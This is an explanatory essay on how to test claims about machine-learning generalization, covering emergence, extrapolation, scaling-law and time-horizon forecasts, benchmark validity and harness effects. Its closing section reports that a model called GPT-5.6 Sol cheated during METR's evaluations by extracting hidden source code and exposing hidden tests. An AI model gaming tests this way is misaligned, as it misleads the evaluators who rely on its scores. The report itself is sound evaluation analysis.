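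Researchers testing for emergence should score the same outputs with several metrics, including exact success, partial credit and the probability of the right answer, and compare each score with that of a baseline with no information about the task. They should also report easy and hard questions separately, because pooling them can hide smoother trends within each group. They need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success when the true rate is 0.1%. On a test with four options, about 1,800 questions are enough to estimate a near-chance accuracy to within 2 percentage points.

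Researchers should put comparable effort into finding good prompts for every model, and test all models with the same tools and harness. A little fine-tuning can reveal abilities in the smaller models that prompts miss, but researchers should report how many examples it took.

To show that an ability was unpredictable, researchers need to record a forecast, with a margin of error, before they train or test the larger models. A straight line through chance results is too weak a forecast to count. They should also try forecasts based on the loss per token, the formula for long answers and the fine-tuning method. If all of these fail, the ability was unpredictable by those methods. If one succeeds, the rise may be sharp and important without being emergent in the full sense.

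## Extrapolation beyond the training inputs and beyond the models measured

A model extrapolates when it gets an input outside its training range, such as a text twice as long as any in its training data. Researchers extrapolate when they use earlier models to forecast how later ones will behave. They can test an existing model on longer texts now, but they can't check a forecast until the later models exist.

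### Support, convex hull and learned representation

Whether a model extrapolates depends on how researchers define the boundary around its training data, and they use at least three definitions. One is the support, which is everything the training distribution could produce. Another is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training case. For single numbers, this is the range from the smallest to the largest. A third is the region that the training data fill in the learned representation, meaning the features a network computes.

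These boundaries can differ even in a simple case. Suppose the training inputs are numbers from 1 to 2 and from 4 to 5, and a network first takes the absolute value of its input.

| New input | In the support? | In the convex hull? | In the region filled in the learned representation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| −1.5 | No | No | Yes |
| 7 | No | No | No |

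The network can't distinguish −1.5 from 1.5, so it gives both the same answer. That answer is right if the sign doesn't matter to the task, but may be wrong if it does. The model can therefore be wrong even on an input inside the learned boundary, which it treats like its training inputs.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines extrapolation error as the expected loss over a distribution of inputs outside the support of the training distribution. Training data alone cannot ensure that this error is small, because two rules can agree on the whole support and disagree everywhere else. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls the problem ill-posed without assumptions about how a new input relates to the training inputs.

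The theorem assumes that two kinds of hidden factors produce each image. One kind determines the label and stays within its training range. The other, such as the background or camera angle, may leave its training range but has no effect on the label. If the changing factor affects only a limited part of the image, the theorem shows that the label can be recovered however extreme the change, so a cow can still be recognized on the moon. If it affects every pixel, as a new camera angle does, the change must be moderate and the classes well separated. The theorem concerns what a suitable method could recover, and a model that tells cows from camels by the landscape would still fail to recognize the cow on the moon.

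For models trained on images and text from the web, it is difficult even to tell which inputs fall outside the range of the training data. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *OODBench* that such models have no fixed list of categories, so an unusual category may still have appeared in training. Outsiders also can't inspect the training data of most leading models.

### The convex-hull argument

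Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that nearly every new case lies outside the convex hull if each case consists of more than about 100 numbers. They cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly lies outside the hull of N earlier points unless N exceeds roughly

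2^(d/2) / d

This threshold is about 670,000 points for d = 50 and 11 trillion for d = 100. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values.

To see why this happens, consider that a new case is outside the hull if any one of its values is higher or lower than in every training case. With 50,000 training cases, the chance of this is 0.004% for a single value but about 12% for 3,072 independent values. The hull also excludes cases that are extreme in some combination of values, and there are far more combinations than values. (Real pixels are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the trend.)

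Balestriero and colleagues show that new photographs can fall outside the convex hull of the training photographs even if photographs vary in only a few underlying ways, because that variation can follow a curve. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional, but no point on it lies in the convex hull of any other points on it. The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space that contains the data.

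Using learned features did not keep test images inside the hull of the training images either. A network pretrained on ImageNet produced 512 features for each image. With 10 of these features, chosen at random, 90% of ImageNet test images were inside the hull. This fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that such networks extrapolate almost all the time and, since the networks still classify images well, that hull membership doesn't indicate how well a model generalizes.

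*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation in this sense even without a distribution shift. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) had also concluded that the hull is useless in practice when there are more dimensions than cases. If a study measures 20,000 genes in each of 100 patients, the patients lie in a flat space of at most 99 dimensions, and a new patient will almost never fall exactly within it.

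In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replies that the convex hull is the wrong boundary. He trained small networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, then used a second network to compress the 128 features in their last hidden layer. Often 8 numbers, or even 4, were enough to keep the original accuracy. In this compressed space, most test images lay inside the hull.

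With 16 numbers, only about half the test images were inside the hull, so he could compare hull membership with distance to the nearest training image. Distance was a much better predictor of whether the network would classify an image correctly. Images outside the hull but close to a training image were usually classified correctly, while those inside it but far from any training image were more likely to be misclassified.

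Both papers therefore reject the hull as a guide to accuracy, although Balestriero and colleagues say that networks extrapolate and Bonnasse-Gahot says that they interpolate. The finding about distance is more useful than the choice between those words, but it comes from small networks on two datasets. Hull membership after compression is also weak evidence by itself. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a cube with 8 or more dimensions and plotted them in two dimensions, using eight popular methods. Every corner is outside the hull of the others, but none of the plots preserved this. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression was less arbitrary, because it had to keep enough information for the network to classify the images.

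### Straight lines beyond the training range

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. A network of these units computes a function made of straight pieces. Many short pieces can approximate a curve closely, but the function has only finitely many, so it must eventually continue in a straight line.

Xu and colleagues prove that infinitely wide two-layer networks trained in very small steps quickly become nearly linear along any direction from the origin. The slope of the network's output approaches a constant, and the gap between them at distance t shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines explained more than 99% of the variation in the predictions outside the training range.

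Suppose a network has learned x² perfectly between −1 and 1. The slope of x² at x = 1 is 2, so if the network continues with that slope, it predicts

f(x) = 1 + 2(x − 1) = 2x − 1

At x = 3, this gives 5, while the true value is 9. At x = 10, it gives 19 instead of 100. The example is idealized, since the theorem establishes that the slope approaches a constant, but not that this constant equals the slope at the edge. A test on new numbers between −1 and 1 would not reveal this error, no matter how many numbers it included.

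If the true function is linear, a network can extrapolate it correctly, provided that the training data cover every direction from the origin. Xu and colleagues found much larger errors when some inputs were always positive or always negative in the training data. Developers can also build the nonlinear part of a problem into the network. For example, a network learning a quadratic function has only a linear function left to learn if it receives x² as an input. The same approach helps with finding the shortest route through a road network, where the distance to a town is the minimum, over neighbouring towns, of the distance to the neighbour plus the length of the connecting road. If the network's design already takes the minimum, the network only has to learn addition, which is linear and extrapolates correctly to longer roads.

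The built-in part has to suit the problem. Two-layer networks with units that square their inputs extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer versions did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. Whether a network extrapolates well can therefore depend on what its designers already knew about the answer.

### Length generalization

A common test of extrapolation in language models is whether they perform well on inputs longer than those in training, which is called length generalization. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) tested a checkpoint of SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, that had been trained on texts of up to about 4,000 tokens. In the "needle" task, a model must find one fact in a long, otherwise irrelevant text. RULER is a broader collection of long-text tasks that includes needle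 tasks.

The researchers trained the checkpoint further on texts of the same length, with and without dropout. All the scores below are out of 100.

| Further training | Needle, 4K | Needle, 8K | Needle, 256K | RULER, 4K | RULER, 8K | RULER, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Without dropout | 100 | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Dropout in the usual place | 100 | 82.2 | 0 | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
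| Dropout after normalization | 100 | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |

The original checkpoint had a perfect needle score at its training length but failed the task when the text was twice as long. Dropout in the right place extended perfect needle scores to 64 times the training length, but the same model lost about two thirds of its RULER score by 32K. Its success on the needle task therefore doesn't show that it can handle long texts in general. It also scored 9.4 points lower on RULER than the original checkpoint at the original length.

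Where dropout is applied matters because transformers normalize, or rescale, their internal values before each layer. If dropout sets some values to zero before normalization, the values vary more, and normalization then reduces their average. This reduction disappears when dropout is switched off after training, so the next layer receives values that differ systematically from those in training. If dropout is applied after normalization, the average is the same in training and in use.

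Longer training can also make extrapolation worse. Vasylenko and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters on texts of 2K tokens and tested them on RULER at 4K to 8K. With weight decay, performance peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without weight decay, the peak was 55% higher and came at 44,000 steps, but the score had fallen to almost half that peak by the end of training. Vasylenko and colleagues describe this as overfitting to length, which a developer who measured performance only at 2K would miss.

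Training runs with similar accuracy at the trained lengths can also differ widely in accuracy on longer inputs. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on 20 to 60 digits. The networks apply the same block of layers repeatedly, which should suit addition because longer numbers need more steps. Some runs kept working on much longer numbers, while others with similar accuracy below 20 digits failed on numbers only slightly longer than those in training.

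Varying the number of repetitions at random during training made the runs more alike. When the network also learned how to choose that number, average accuracy on the longer additions rose from 22.1% to 45.0%, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 9.9 to 2.7 points. These accuracies overestimate performance in ordinary use, because the researchers used the correct answer to pick the best number of repetitions for each problem. When the network chose the number itself, accuracy was 39.2%. Less variation did not always mean better extrapolation. On a copying task, the learned method reduced the standard deviation from 13.2 to 2.7 points but lowered accuracy from 68.7% to 43.2%.

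A model may also have seen the relevant length in another task. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) trained transformers on a main task with short inputs and a related task with longer ones. The transformers could then do the main task at the longer length too, although those trained on either task alone did not generalize to longer inputs. For a language model trained on varied text, saying that an input is longer than any example of its task may therefore be a much weaker claim than saying that it is longer than any training text.

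Theory offers some guidance on how long the training inputs need to be. In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) prove that length generalization occurs when shorter inputs can reproduce the transformer's internal behaviour on longer ones. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) find that lengthening the training inputs can be exponentially more efficient than adding more of them. Both results concern idealized transformers, so they don't establish how long the training inputs must be for a particular language model.

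### Materials with new elements

In chemistry, it is harder to tell which new cases are far from the training data than it is with length, which has an obvious scale. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran over 700 tests, each time removing a whole group of materials from the training data and then evaluating models on that group. A group might be all compounds that contain a given element, or all crystals with a given symmetry. The models mainly predicted formation energy, the energy gained or lost when a compound forms from its elements. They ranged from boosted decision trees, a fairly simple method, to graph networks and a language model. The data came from three databases with 76,000 to about a million entries.

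Most of the tests were easy. The performance measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average. On one database, a graph network scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements left out of training, and boosted trees did so for 68%. The main failures were on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

How a model represents elements helps explain the successes. Most of the models describe an element by properties such as its electronegativity and position in the periodic table, so an element missing from the training data can still resemble its neighbours. The language model treats each element as a separate symbol, and it did worst in most of these tests despite good results on ordinary test data. Symmetry was also often a poor measure of novelty. A slightly distorted cubic crystal no longer counts as cubic, so removing all cubic crystals from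 the training data leaves near-copies of them behind.

To find which test cases were really new, Li and colleagues projected the models' internal features onto a two-dimensional map and estimated the density of training data around each case. They counted a case as inside the training region if the density was above 0.001. When they left oxygen out of the training data, 87% of the oxygen compounds fell outside the region. Predictions for those compounds had an R² near 0, while predictions for the ones inside had an R² above 0.9. When they left out magnesium, 76% of the magnesium compounds fell inside the region.

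One of the tests had appeared earlier in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023), which trained models on compounds of up to four elements and cited their success on compounds of five or more as emergent generalization. Li and colleagues found that 92% of the compounds of five or more elements lay inside the training region. The models' error on these compounds was lower than on ordinary test data, and it fell gradually as the training set grew. Although the test was out-of-distribution, it therefore gave little evidence of extrapolation or emergence.

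More data increased the error in some of the hard tests. On hydrogen compounds, the graph network's average error rose fivefold as the training set grew from ten thousand to a million materials without hydrogen. The errors centred on zero with the smaller set, but the model trained on the larger one systematically predicted energies that were too high. Error on ordinary test data fell throughout, so a developer who checked only that would have concluded that more data helped.

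The map is less reliable than these results. A two-dimensional projection can place distant cases next to each other, and a different density threshold would change the 92%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that density tracks error only loosely. Still, the large differences in R² between cases inside and outside the region suggest the map captured something real, and the hydrogen result doesn't depend on the map. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2025), the journal version in *Communications Materials*, keeps the conclusion that more training has limited or adverse effects on the hardest tasks.

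### Scaling laws

Developers forecast the loss of a large model by training smaller ones and fitting a curve, called a scaling law. A common form is

L(C) = F + A · C^(−α)

C is the computing power used for training, F is a floor that more computing power cannot lower, and A and α determine how fast the loss approaches it. Suppose three models, each trained with ten times the computing power of the last, have losses of 3.20, 2.70 and 2.35. The second improvement, 0.35, is 0.7 times the first, 0.50. If each further improvement is also 0.7 times the one before, the next two losses will be about 2.11 and 1.93, and the floor is 1.53.

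Small measurement errors have a larger effect the further the forecast extends. If the third loss had been 2.34 instead of 2.35, the forecast for the fifth model would be 1.89 instead of 1.93, and the floor would be 1.41. The formula is also an assumption. Several curves can fit the measured range equally well and give different forecasts beyond it, just as two rules can agree on the support and disagree elsewhere.

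Forecasting success on a particular task is harder, because it also requires a stable relationship between the loss and the task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing results and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could completely change the trend. They counted scaling as predictable if the results closely fit a straight line after a simple transformation, so a more flexible formula might have predicted some of the other cases. But a more flexible formula also needs more measurements, and large models are expensive. An improving average can also hide a growing error on a particular group of cases, as with the hydrogen compounds.

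### METR's time horizons

Some forecasts use the release date instead of computing power. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software. It fits a curve to a model's success rate against task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes.

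If the horizon doubles every T days, then after t days it is

H(t) = H(0) · 2^(t/T)

METR's table gave different doubling times depending on which models the trend included. Extrapolating one year ahead from 320 minutes with these doubling times produces very different forecasts.

| Models included | Doubling time | Forecast after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
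| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

All three forecasts assume steady exponential growth and use measurements from the same table. The choice of starting year alone changes the forecast almost fivefold. By comparison, a March 2026 correction by METR lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which would reduce 92 hours to no less than 73.

Later measurements suggest faster growth than the 196-day trend. Claude Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours, while the 196-day and 89-day trends predicted about 7 and 9 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Other estimates of the doubling time fall between 89 and 196 days. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gave 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and *When AI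 builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gave roughly four months for the trend.

METR considers 50% time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because they lie at the edge of what the tasks can measure. If a model solves most of even the longest tasks, its success rate would fall to 50% only on tasks longer than those, so METR has to extrapolate. Suppose a model solves 90% of 4-hour tasks and 16 out of 20 tasks that take 8 hours. A standard logistic curve, in which the odds of success fall by the same factor with each doubling of task length, puts its 50% horizon at 26 hours. Solving one more of the 8-hour tasks would raise the horizon to 108 hours. The estimate also depends on how METR counts attempts in which a model cheats. METR described its June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

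A forecast of 92 hours therefore extrapolates both to future models and to tasks longer than the test can reliably measure. METR could not confirm it without longer tasks.

### Evidence for a claim of extrapolation

Developers who claim that a model extrapolates should name the boundary and show that the test cases lie beyond it. When the boundary is input length, they should report the longest training input for the task and for related tasks. For a boundary in the learned representation, they should check that the result holds with several projections and thresholds, and without any projection.

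They should then report performance at several distances beyond the boundary, on more than one task and for every training run. The needle results support the claim that a model can find one fact in texts 64 times as long as those in training, but not that it can use such texts in general. Developers who choose settings such as the number of repetitions must do so without seeing the test answers.

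As with claims of emergence, researchers should record a forecast about later models in advance, including its formula and the models it is based on. They can test the method by fitting it to the smaller or older models already measured and predicting the rest. The gap between the fitted and predicted models should be as large in the test as in the forecast, because a method that works for models with four times the computing power may fail at a hundred times. Researchers should also show how the forecast changes with other plausible formulas and starting dates.

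The measurements have to be precise enough to tell the forecasts apart. Suppose each new time horizon is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. A single measurement could then fit both the 89-day and the 196-day trend until their forecasts differ by a factor of four, which takes about 11 months.

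## From a benchmark score to a claim about the model

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Suppose a model solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Its developers could cite that 75% as evidence of in-distribution generalization (it will solve new Olympiad problems), performance under distribution shift (it will solve university problems), transfer (its training in mathematics helps it reason about law) or robustness (it would still succeed if someone reworded the problems). They might also call the ability emergent if smaller models solved none of the problems, claim extrapolation if the problems are harder than any in the training data, or claim calibration if the model stated 75% confidence each time. But if the training data contained the problems and their solutions, the score may show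 only that optimization succeeded.

The same score can be cited for all these claims because it rules out so little. Even for the narrowest claim, about new problems from the same source, 15 successes in 20 give a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 91% for the success rate. The other claims require information that the score doesn't contain, such as results from a model without the earlier training.

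### Olympiad problems, textbook algebra and human-level reasoning

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, propose three questions for getting from a measurement to a claim:

1. Does the claim concern a criterion or a construct? A criterion is something one can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular linear algebra textbook. A construct is abstract, such as mathematical reasoning, and one can measure it only through indicators.
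2. Does the claim concern the same property that the test measured, or a different one?
3. Does the measurement support the claim directly, or only by way of a construct? One can argue from Olympiad accuracy to textbook accuracy because the problems use similar techniques. One can also argue that Olympiad accuracy shows mathematical reasoning, and that mathematical reasoning implies textbook accuracy, but then both steps need evidence.

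A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. Salaudeen and colleagues compare two claims about a model that solves Olympiad problems accurately. They think it is reasonable to claim that the model can also answer textbook questions on linear algebra. The claim that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert has much weaker support, because human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and Olympiad problems provide little evidence of these.

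Even the first claim could be wrong. Olympiad problems are meant to be solvable without university mathematics, so a model could do well on them and still know little linear algebra. But anyone can easily check this claim by giving the model the textbook questions, while no single test like that exists for human-level reasoning.

Salaudeen and colleagues borrow several kinds of validity from psychology and educational testing. Four of them matter most here:

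- Content validity: the test covers the relevant cases.
- Criterion validity: the score agrees with, or predicts, an accepted measure of the thing that matters.
- Construct validity: the test measures the intended abstract ability, all of it and nothing else.
- External validity: the result holds in other settings.

A test on new cases from the training distribution mainly supports content validity, while tests under distribution shift address external validity. Even if a model passes both kinds of test, that does not show that the tests measure "reasoning".

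### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how the creators of language-model benchmarks justify such claims. The researchers started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and a keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. They checked GPT-4o mini's relevance decisions against human labels on 50 articles, then used it to narrow the set to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

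The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its creators concluded. Some of the main results were:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability or behaviour to be measured | 78.2% |
| Chose tasks only because they were readily available | 12.3% |
| Chose some tasks for that reason | another 27.0% |
| Used exact matching for at least some scores | 81.3% |
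| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% concerned something whose meaning experts dispute, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Readily available tasks can mislead, and Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME mathematics competition, which forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME problems therefore wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

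The percentages are approximate because the coding required judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to giving the same answer 76% of the time. The review also counts whether articles offered evidence of validity, which is easier to establish than whether the evidence was good. A benchmark whose creators never discussed validity could still be good. Even so, the 16.0% figure for statistical tests is low enough that moderate coding errors would hardly change the conclusion that most of these articles compared models without showing that the differences exceeded chance.

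### Three accounts of validity

Asking for "evidence of construct validity" leaves open what would count as such evidence. Philosophers and psychologists have given three main answers:

- On the causal account, which Denny Borsboom defends, a test of reasoning is valid only if reasoning exists as a real attribute and differences in it cause differences in scores.
- On the inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, the question is whether evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from the scores and the uses they make of them.
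- On the nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955, an ability gets its meaning from its relations to other abilities and to measurements. Researchers validate a test by checking whether its scores show the expected relations.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues for the third. He objects to the causal account because nobody has found a component of a language model that corresponds to reasoning. Researchers have traced mechanisms only for much narrower abilities, such as adding numbers or recalling where Paris is. He objects to the inferential account because it focuses on how people use a score and offers little help in saying what "reasoning" means. Kane himself accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs typically need a network of relations to support them.

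Freiesleben's procedure starts with the network. For reasoning, he suggests the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which treats reasoning as a broad ability composed of narrower tasks, such as continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning. Researchers would then build a benchmark for each task and check it separately. For example, two independent tests of sequence continuation should rank models similarly. The reasoning score would be a weighted average of the task scores. Finally, researchers would compare scores across many models to test the theory's predictions that reasoning correlates with working memory (a convergent check) and not with emotional intelligence (a discriminant check).

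If the data disagree with the network, either the tests or the theory may be wrong. Some studies suggest that language models combine strong reasoning with weak working memory, which the human theory would not predict. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. Although he admits that the human theory may not fit language models, he prefers to start from it because people will read "reasoning" in its human sense anyway. But researchers could protect the theory indefinitely by blaming one test after another, so they would do well to state in advance which results would make them revise it.

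Borsboom objects that correlations are never enough. Freiesleben replies that if abilities do cause scores, the correlations should appear, so they are at least a necessary condition. The reply is sound, but correlations found among existing models can still break down for a new one, just as the link between cows and grass broke down for a new photographer. If a developer trains a model heavily on sequence puzzles, its score on them may stop indicating anything about its ability with syllogisms. Knowing what causes the scores would help predict such failures, so causal evidence is worth having even if one rejects Borsboom's definition.

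The accounts are also easier to combine than one might expect from the dispute. Freiesleben describes the framework of Salaudeen and colleagues as largely inferential, with networks built in. A developer deciding whether to trust a model with tax forms could use a network to choose what to test, but would still need to test the model on tax forms.

### Separating ability from model size

Correlations between benchmarks can also arise because large models do better than small ones at nearly everything, and a convergent check could pass for that reason alone. If size accounts for half of the variation in each of two scores, and the other halves are unrelated, the scores will have a correlation of 0.5, although among models of the same size it would be 0.

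Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, addresses this problem with a statistical model. The usual method, factor analysis, explains many test scores by a few hidden abilities plus errors specific to each test. In an earlier study of 29 language models, one of the three abilities it found had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Kearns suspected that such "abilities" were partly model size under another name. His structured capabilities model therefore includes size explicitly:

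abilities of model j = w · log(n_j) + remainder

scores of model j = L · (abilities of model j) + errors

Here n_j is the number of parameters in model j, w is the effect of size on each ability, and L is the effect of each ability on each score. The remainder is the part of an ability that size doesn't explain. Kearns transforms the scores before fitting to account for guessing and the ceiling at 100%.

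He used results for 4,395 open models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. His statistical model fitted the results better than ordinary factor analysis did, by measures that penalize complexity, and the dominant factor that had tracked size disappeared. It also predicted scores on held-out groups of questions better than a method based on scaling laws.

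The prediction test is useful evidence because abilities that merely summarized the fitted scores would not be expected to predict new ones well. But the held-out questions came from the same collection, so the test doesn't show that the abilities would predict performance on practical work. The models are also far from independent. An earlier study of the same leaderboard reduced 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones. Parameter count leaves out the amount of training, which may account for some of what remains in Kearns's "abilities".

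### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A score also depends on the harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games where the player must discover the rules and the goal without instructions. Its score compares the player's actions with a human baseline, so it isn't just the share of games solved. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published results for two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The rows show how much reasoning the model was set to do.

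| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier discoveries stay available.

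The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ in reasoning effort as well as harness. The adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at "high". With no reasoning effort, Astra in the adapter scored 34 points more than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness. The score is far from robust to a change of harness.

Astra scored 62.7% when it had to work from its own notes, through an interface that other models also use. That score can be compared with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, scored in the standard harness. The 99.9% is the score for Astra together with OpenAI's memory features, and it supports a claim about what that system can do in games of this kind. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. That comparison changes both the model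 and the harness, so it overstates what the new model contributed.

The lower figure also depends on the harness, so it isn't the score of "the model itself". Before Astra's launch, OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Turning on two memory features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but it is right that a test measures the harness along with the model, and ARC Prize's own table supports this. A model that learns games well but keeps poor notes would do badly in the standard harness.

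ARC Prize still keeps that harness because it thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should manage under those conditions, and because it wants to compare developers fairly. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page now identifies the harness for each result. A customer choosing a product may care more about the adapter score, provided the product uses the same features.

Neither score is enough to support the broader claim that some people attached to the launch. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. By ARC Prize's definition, an AGI would match people both in the range of skills it can learn and in how efficiently it learns them. The puzzle games test only a small part of this. ARC Prize says it is not claiming Astra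 is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the real world.

"Human-level on ARC-AGI-3" needs a definition. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run in the adapter harness at maximum effort. But the baseline is the median for only those people who completed the level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, although ARC Prize found that humans can solve every game.

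If Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 reflected a similar jump in general ability, other broad tests should show it too. But TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at launch, the same as the model it replaced. Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index with harder tasks soon afterwards, so the tie may not hold on later versions. Still, the result suggests that Astra improved more in some abilities than in others.

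### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the model and the harness stayed the same, and the result depended on how evaluators counted cheating. METR (2026) tested Sol on the software tasks behind its 50% time horizon. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that exposed the hidden tests. (This was cheating during a test, unlike the reward hacking that can develop in training.)

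| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the first figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the last equals nearly seven working weeks.

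How evaluators count cheating can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solves it honestly three times, cheats successfully five times and fails twice. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if evaluators discard the five cheating attempts.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which supports a claim about how often Sol completes tasks within the rules under these test conditions. This is close to what an employer would want to know. The method may understate what Sol could do if cheating were impossible, since Sol might have been able to solve the same tasks properly. In the example, the success rate without cheating could be from 30% to 80%, depending on how the five attempts that used the shortcut would have gone without it.

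A score that counts cheating as success is evidence of how well a model can get tasks marked as complete by any available means. That could matter to someone worried about a model defeating its safeguards. But the score is poor evidence of software engineering skill, because finding the expected answer in hidden code can take the same effort whether the task would take a person an hour or a month.

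If evaluators leave out the attempts in which Sol cheated, the result describes only the attempts in which it didn't, and those may not be typical. If Sol cheats mainly when a task is too hard for it, excluding the cheating attempts makes it look more capable than it is. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative, and the upper end of the interval is almost 900 times the lower end.

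METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It notes that the rate of cheating can also depend on the prompts and the wording of the tasks. METR concluded that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. The trend is weak evidence about any one model, because it would mislead if that model were exceptional. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

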